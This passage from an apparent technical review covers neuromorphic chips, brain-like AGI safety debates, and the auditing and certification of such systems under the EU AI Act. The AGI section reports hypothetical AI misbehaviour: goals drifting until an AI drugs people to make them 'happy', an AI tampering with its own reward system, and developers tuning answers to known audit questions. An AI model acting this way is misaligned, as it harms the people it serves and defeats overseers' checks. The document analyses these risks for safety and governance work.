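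Calibration probably explains much of this success. Each neuron had 24 analog settings, which made 3,072 values to adjust in all. Without calibration, for example, the membrane time constant at its longest setting was 915 ± 140 microseconds, a spread of 15%. Mendolia and colleagues gave every simulated neuron the same settings and left the errors uncorrected.

The AdEx circuits depart from the equations in places. The exponential current cannot grow without limit as it does in the equations, because the circuit saturates. This hardly affects spike times, since the potential is already rising very fast by then. An inspector interested in spike times can therefore tolerate a large error in one part of the model, provided that someone has checked its effect.

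Even "slight deviations" may be too large for a proof. If a neuron fires five spikes in a burst instead of four, the pattern is still right, but a downstream neuron receives 25% more input. Billaudelle and colleagues give no numerical limit on such errors, and they demonstrate the patterns in response to a constant current, not to irregular spikes from other neurons.

The two studies don't show whether fidelity itself reduces predictability, because they differ in calibration, current and circuit design as well as in the neuron model. A fairer test would use the same calibrated neurons in LIF and AdEx mode, send them the same spike trains, and compare how much the outputs differ from each model's predictions. BrainScaleS-2 would suit this test because its users can switch off parts of the neuron circuit.

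### The debate over brain-like AI

A similar disagreement concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. In this debate, "neuromorphic" describes AI that imitates the brain's methods, whatever hardware it runs on.

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly argued in 2017 that imitating the brain would make an AI system safer. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), they reasoned that people already know a great deal about human drives and could use this knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the system's training. For instance, if a system had a drive for social approval, its assessors could start from what psychologists know about people who seek approval. The essay *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself* goes further and proposes an AI that is brain-like throughout, not just in perception,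 and that people would raise much like a child.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, compares building a neuromorphic AI to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he says programmers could combine a few principles of the brain and succeed without knowing why the result works. He would prefer a mathematical approach that forces them to understand the system and might let them prove theorems about its behaviour. *Neuromorphic AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Alex_Altair and plex, likewise points out that the makers of such a system need to understand its workings only well enough to simulate them.

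A second objection is that a partial copy of a brain may lack what makes people safe. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) attributes to Bostrom the view that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous of three kinds. It would be messier than an AI designed from scratch, but would not automatically have the compassion that a complete emulation of a particular person's brain would inherit. Eth draws expected safety as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a brain, safety first falls because the system gets messier, then rises steeply once the copy is close enough to include human values. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on measurements.

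Even a complete copy might not behave like the original. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes the objection that an emulated person might act less morally because they would have different abilities and live in a very different environment. Eth is more optimistic, because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychologists could screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies.

Jilk and colleagues respond to the demand for theorems by arguing that proofs will probably be hard for any kind of AGI. The networks that researchers have verified so far are small, which supports this. The review's own example of a successful proof is for a conventional network of 300 units. But the argument only removes an advantage of the rival designs. It doesn't show that knowledge of people carries over to a system with only some of the brain's mechanisms.

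*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a later paper by the same four researchers (Herd, Read and colleagues), examines one mechanism in detail. People acquire new goals by association. For example, they come to want money for its own sake because it leads to other rewards. This makes human goals drift, and similar drift would be dangerous in a powerful AI. Permanently fixing the AI's goals might not solve this, because the system may come to interpret them differently as it learns. An AI told to make people happy might eventually decide that drugging them is the best way to do so.

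Association gives people some protection against such reinterpretation. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because helping has become a goal in itself. Herd and colleagues therefore consider a human-like motivation system easier to build and safer than fixed goals. However, they add that it could lead an AI to tamper with its own reward system, as some people do with drugs. In their analysis, each design that reduces one kind of goal change makes another more likely.

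Another option is to copy only selected abilities. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) surveys ways to do this, such as training AI systems on brain recordings or building sensory systems that imitate the brain's. An article by one of its co-authors, The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, describes a program that labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. An AI that shared the brain's resistance to such noise would be more predictable. The article also warns against assuming that everything human is safe, and acknowledges that scientists don't yet know why people have this resistance. Bostrom's concern therefore still applies to anyone who copies the ability before understanding it.

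Some safety researchers think the important questions are about algorithms rather than the circuits that run them. The goals a system learns depend on how it calculates its rewards and uses them to choose actions, and the same algorithm can run on spiking neurons or an ordinary processor. On this view, a system could learn the way a brain does and still have goals that no human has, because its designers gave it different rewards. Biologically realistic neurons would then reveal little about its goals. Herd and colleagues' arguments also concern algorithms, since none depends on how the neurons work.

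An argument about an algorithm applies to a chip only if the chip carries out that algorithm. In one of their power simulations, Mendolia and colleagues switched a neuron from firing 23 single spikes per second to firing 18 three-spike bursts per second, a total of 54 spikes. If a system represented reward by a neuron's firing rate, an unintended switch like this would more than double the reward without any change in the algorithm.

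## Can neuromorphic systems be audited and certified?

An audit is a structured evaluation of whether an AI system meets stated requirements, and a certificate records that it did. For a neuromorphic system, the value of both depends on how much of the chip the auditor can examine and whether the chip changes afterwards.

### Three kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish audits by what the auditor can see:

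- In a black-box audit, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs.
- In a white-box audit, the auditor has full access to the system's inner workings, including its weights and internal activity, and can retrain it to see what changes.
- In an outside-the-box audit, the auditor receives information about how developers built the system and how people use it, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests.

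They call partial access to the inner workings grey-box access.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits alone are too weak, partly because they miss rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random queries have only a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

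*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that black-box testing works regardless of what is inside the system and that its results describe how the actual system behaves. Both advantages matter for an analog chip, because the auditor can test it without an accurate model of its circuits.

The circuits of a mixed-signal chip can limit an auditor's access even if the owner does not. An auditor with every document about a BrainScaleS-1 wafer could still record only a tiny fraction of its membrane voltages at once, so the audit would be closer to grey-box than white-box.

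### The case that audits fail

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems resist all three kinds of audit and also escape other forms of regulation. Their argument has six premises:

1. Audits and regulations assume a system that stays the same long enough for people to test, inspect and document it.
2. Neuromorphic systems learn continuously, so their weights change during use.
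3. These changes happen in analog circuits or low-level digital ones, where they are hard to record, freeze or reproduce.
4. Tiny differences in weights can change the behaviour of the whole network.
5. The systems learn from unlabelled data in their surroundings, so nobody can fully document the training data.
6. They compute with spikes instead of floating-point operations, so legal thresholds based on such operations miss them.

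Few existing systems fit all six, but for one that does, much of the conclusion follows. Black-box results would soon be out of date, a white-box auditor would have no stable weights to inspect, and the training records would be incomplete.

Continuous learning is optional on these chips. When researchers train a BrainScaleS chip in the loop, the weights stay fixed once the external computer stops writing new ones. BrainScaleS-2 learns by itself only if someone programs its processors to do so.

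Recording the weights is also easier than the third premise suggests. SpiNNaker runs its neurons as software on digital processor cores, so every weight is a number in memory, although Kashif and colleagues describe it as a mixed-signal system. BrainScaleS-2 is mixed-signal, but each chip has roughly 125,000 synapses with 6-bit weights, so a complete copy of a chip's weights takes less than 100 kilobytes. The premise fits chips that store weights as electrical resistances much better.

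Monteforte and Wolf showed that the fourth premise is true of exact spike times in some networks, but it isn't necessarily true of a network's answers. Weis and colleagues' networks stayed fairly accurate on a chip whose circuits altered the effect of every weight, though an auditor would still have to test the particular inputs that matter.

### NorthPole neither spikes nor learns

Kashif and colleagues support the premise about computation mainly with NorthPole, an IBM chip. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a 3-billion-parameter language model on 16 of these chips. The model was a transformer, the conventional type of network behind most language models. They trained it beforehand on a trillion tokens (words or word fragments), then rounded most of its weights to 4-bit integers and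 trained it further to recover the lost accuracy. The weights are loaded onto the chips at the start and stay there.

NorthPole's designers, quoted in Neural Loop's *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*, write that the chip does not support training and that its control is deterministic. The Next Platform adds that NorthPole runs on a clock, unlike TrueNorth, IBM's earlier spiking chip. Yet Kashif and colleagues cite Appuswamy and colleagues for the claim that neuromorphic systems update themselves in real time.

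A regulator could easily count NorthPole's operations as well, although they are integer rather than floating-point operations. Each of the chip's 256 cores performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 4-bit precision, and *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports 115 quadrillion operations per second for a rack of 288 cards.

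The paper's headline figure, that NorthPole is about 73 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100 graphics processor, also depends on the comparison. It is for an H100 that handles one request at a time. The measurements of Appuswamy and colleagues give these ratios:

| Processor | Requests at once | Tokens per second per watt | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 73 times |
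| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 8.8 times |
| L4, a low-power processor | 64 | 19.18 | 2.2 times |
| NorthPole | 28 | 42.19 | – |

NorthPole was still more efficient in every case, and it responded faster. But Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure how much power the graphics processors used at each setting. They used one fixed value per processor, and they warn that this may understate the graphics processors' efficiency.

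The next table compares NorthPole with chips that do spike.

| System | Spikes | Weights change during use | Weights can be copied | Identical reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | no | no | yes | yes |
| Digital spiking chip, learning off | yes | no | yes | yes, unless it uses random numbers or its timing varies |
| BrainScaleS-2, learning off | yes | no | yes | no |
| BrainScaleS-2, learning on | yes | yes | yes | no |

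Kashif and colleagues recommend classifying architectures by whether their weights are static, change through continuous learning, or depend on analog states. This would be a better basis for rules than the term "neuromorphic", which covers all three types.

### Thresholds that count training

The NorthPole figures are for inference, the use of a finished model, but the legal thresholds for computation apply to training. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold is for total operations, so it is the same regardless of the chip's speed or efficiency.

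A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For the model on NorthPole, this gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^22

which is about 550 times below the threshold. The result is the same whether the finished model runs on NorthPole or an H100.

If someone trained a very large model with spikes, a regulator would have to decide how to count the additions that each spike triggers. Today's trained spiking networks are too small for this to matter. The network that Papadopouli and colleagues studied has 11.2 million parameters. Even if each parameter took part in 6,000 operations per training image, training would pass 10^25 operations only after about 150 trillion images.

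Kashif and colleagues propose that regulators require makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per inference. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on graphics processors. Energy figures are useful to buyers, but they do not measure risk, because a chip that uses less energy can still make the same mistakes.

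### How learning voids a certificate

Plasticity is an obstacle to certification because the running network may no longer be the one that was proved safe. For example, an LIF neuron with a decay factor of 0.5, a threshold of 1 and one input of weight 0.45 provably never fires, because its potential only approaches 0.9 even if the input spikes at every step. If a learning rule then raises the weight by 0.01 six times, the potential approaches 1.02 instead, and the neuron fires at the sixth step of continuous input.

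The simplest remedy is to switch off learning before the audit and keep it off. If the device needs to learn, its designers could certify a range of weights instead of a single value. The neuron above stays silent at every weight up to 0.5, so the certificate remains valid if the hardware keeps the weight from rising above that. A network with many such ranges is harder to verify, because interval methods would have to allow for uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs, which would loosen their bounds.

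Another option is to let the device learn during the day and verify the new weights at night. Checking 1,000 images against every shift of one spike by one time step would take about 85 minutes at the speed Seong and colleagues reported for a network with 512 hidden neurons. With a budget of two steps, it would take 20 days.

Learning also interferes with black-box tests, because every test input may change the chip's weights. After 30,000 tests, the auditor would have results for a series of slightly different networks. Reloading the saved weights before each test avoids this on chips with digital weights.

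The premise about training data is harder to answer, because an outside-the-box auditor can examine the data that a developer used in the factory, but not what a device learned from in someone's home unless the device kept a record. Recording everything could violate the privacy of the people nearby. On a deterministic digital chip, a recording of the inputs would let an auditor replay the learning and obtain the same weights. On an analog chip, noise would make the replay produce different weights, so the device should also save its actual weights. Hourly copies of the weights on BrainScaleS-2, at 100 kilobytes each, would take up to 2.4 megabytes per day.

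### The weight-change ratio

To monitor learning without exporting the weights, Kashif and colleagues propose a ratio:

weight-change ratio = number of weights modified in a time window / total number of synapses

They say many chips can signal each weight change caused by learning with a one-bit flag, but they name none. A device would sample the flags after a fixed number of inferences and publish the ratio in a log. If the ratio exceeded a set limit, the operator could restrict or isolate the device.

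If learning modifies 200 of a million weights in one window, the ratio is 0.02%. Kashif and colleagues interpret a low, steady ratio as a mostly frozen model and a sudden jump as a sign of learning, changed inputs or possible tampering. But the ratio counts changes without measuring their effect:

| Event in a network with a million synapses | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The weight in the example above rises from 0.45 to 0.51 | 0.0001% | a neuron certified as silent can fire |
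| 300,000 weights rise one step and fall back | 30% | none by the end of the window |
| A memory fault changes a stored weight from 5 to 37 | 0 | the synapse is about seven times as strong |
| A fault changes the routing of spikes | 0 | spikes reach the wrong neurons |
| An analog chip warms up by 40 °C | 0 | firing rates may rise many times over |

The last three events raise no flag because no learning rule caused them. Radiation or ageing can flip a bit in memory, and Spyrou and colleagues report that errors in a weight's most significant bit do the most damage. They also describe experiments in which routing faults reduced performance on programmable digital hardware. Tampering may also go unnoticed, since an attacker could write new weights directly to memory without using the learning rule.

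A low, steady ratio does not guarantee that the model is frozen either. Suppose the device makes 10 inferences per second, each window covers 1,000 inferences, and the ratio stays at 0.1%. If each window changes a different set of synapses, every weight in the network will have changed after about 28 hours.

For a frozen network with digital weights, a checksum of the memory is a better test, because it reveals nearly any change from any cause. For a learning network, the device could count the weights that have left their certified ranges. In the example, the count would go from 0 to 1 when the weight passed 0.5, which would be enough to suspend the certificate. Neither method detects analog drift, so the operator would also have to test the chip's behaviour.

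### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, not on how much computation it does or what type of chip it runs on. An AI system that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. A trained spiking network that controls a pacemaker would therefore probably be covered.

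The most relevant duties are in Articles 10 to 15. Article 10 covers training data, and Article 11 requires technical documentation. Kashif and colleagues attribute the documentation duty to Article 13, but that article covers the information providers give to organizations using the system. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system works, but they do not have to record every weight change.

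Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness may involve backup systems, and developers of systems that continue to learn must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a camera that learns from its own labels could become increasingly confident in a mistake. So the law does not assume that all weights are static. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as one. This exemption might cover changes made by a learning rule with fixed limits on each weight.

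The EU AI Act sets no numerical level of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. For concrete methods, the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* refers developers to ISO/IEC TR 24029, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks.

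None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, reports that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The later date would apply to the pacemaker.

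Cars, another use that Kashif and colleagues mention, fall under separate legislation. According to the amending regulation (Council of the EU, 2026), the AI Act mostly does not apply directly to such products, but the laws that cover them will include corresponding requirements.

Several North American rules that Kashif and colleagues cite were not in force when their paper appeared. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, in January 2025. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law because the bill containing it lapsed that same month. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and not enforce the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, remains but is voluntary.

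### Hardware without a designed layout

Kashif and colleagues' argument fits a more experimental kind of hardware better. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* (Rager and Webster, 2023) discusses networks of tiny wires. A manufacturer puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface, where they settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals pass between wires at the junctions where they cross, and electrodes around the tangle send and receive the signals.

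The wires are arranged differently in every device, so the manufacturer can document the fabrication process but not the wiring. A voltage can also change the network, either by altering how well a junction conducts, which resembles changing a weight, or by breaking and reconnecting a wire, which changes the network's structure.

An auditor could learn little about a network's internal structure from measurements at its electrodes. For a fixed network of resistors with 100 electrodes, these measurements give at most 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 independent numbers. Rager and Webster list a network with 160 million nodes, far too many to reconstruct from so few values. Signals that vary over time would provide more information, but the auditor would also have to determine how each junction responds to them.

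An auditor can still inspect some parts. In reservoir computing, the wires turn an input into a complicated signal, and an ordinary program is trained to interpret it. The auditor can read that program's weights. In physics-aware training, a digital computer optimizes settings that the device receives as an additional input, and the developer can record these settings. The wires themselves would still need black-box tests on every device, since no two devices have the same wiring.

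Rager and Webster acknowledge that researchers cannot yet control such changes well enough to train the networks through them alone, and that current networks have mainly short-term memory. They also consider the objection that ordinary computers could simulate the hardware, so existing safety methods would apply. They reply that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, and that even a perfect simulation would need new methods of interpretation. The second point is plausible, because the microprocessor study showed that researchers can have a complete record of a system's activity without understanding how it works.

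### An audit file for a mixed-signal device

A designed mixed-signal chip offers much more to document. A workable audit file could have nine parts, shown here with the AI Act articles they would help satisfy.

| Part | Contents | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | serial number, circuit layout, faulty circuits that the network avoids | 11 |
| Configuration | stored weights, spike routing and analog settings, with a checksum | 11 |
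| Calibration | measured values and remaining errors, with date and temperature | 11, 15 |
| Training | data sources, method, and whether the chip took part | 10, 11 |
| Proofs | exact property, model, parameter ranges, starting potentials and time limit | 15 |
| Chip tests | number of runs and failures, inputs, temperature, rest between runs | 15 |
| Fault tests | faults introduced on purpose and their effects | 15 |
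| Learning | whether it is off, or which weights may change and within what limits | 11, 15 |
| Operating log | temperatures, alarms, saved weights and repeated tests | 12 |

The assumptions in a proof have to match the calibration of the chip. Suppose a proof assumes that every threshold is within 10% of its target, and calibration leaves normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%. On a chip with 512 neurons, about 23 thresholds would fall outside the assumed range. The developer would have to widen the range in the proof, recalibrate those neurons or leave them out of the network.

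Fault tests can start in software. Spyrou and colleagues name two open-source programs, SpikingJet and SpikeFI, that can disable simulated neurons or flip bits in their weights. Such tests are much faster than detailed circuit simulations, but they do not fully cover the circuits around the network, so the developer should also test faults in the routing and settings on hardware.

An auditor of a mixed-signal chip needs access to the chip itself as well as its weights, because weights trained on one chip may work less well on another. Since the tests have to run on the original chip, mixed-signal systems suit the arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, in which auditors can run any procedure on a system but cannot copy its weights.

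Finally, the file should state when it stops being valid, for example outside the tested temperatures, after a failed checksum or a year after calibration. Regular tests with a fixed input can reveal drift before then. If the chip gave the right label in 98% of runs during the audit, an unchanged chip would score 90 or lower out of 100 in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. After such a result, the device should switch to a backup until someone has recalibrated the chip and repeated the audit tests.
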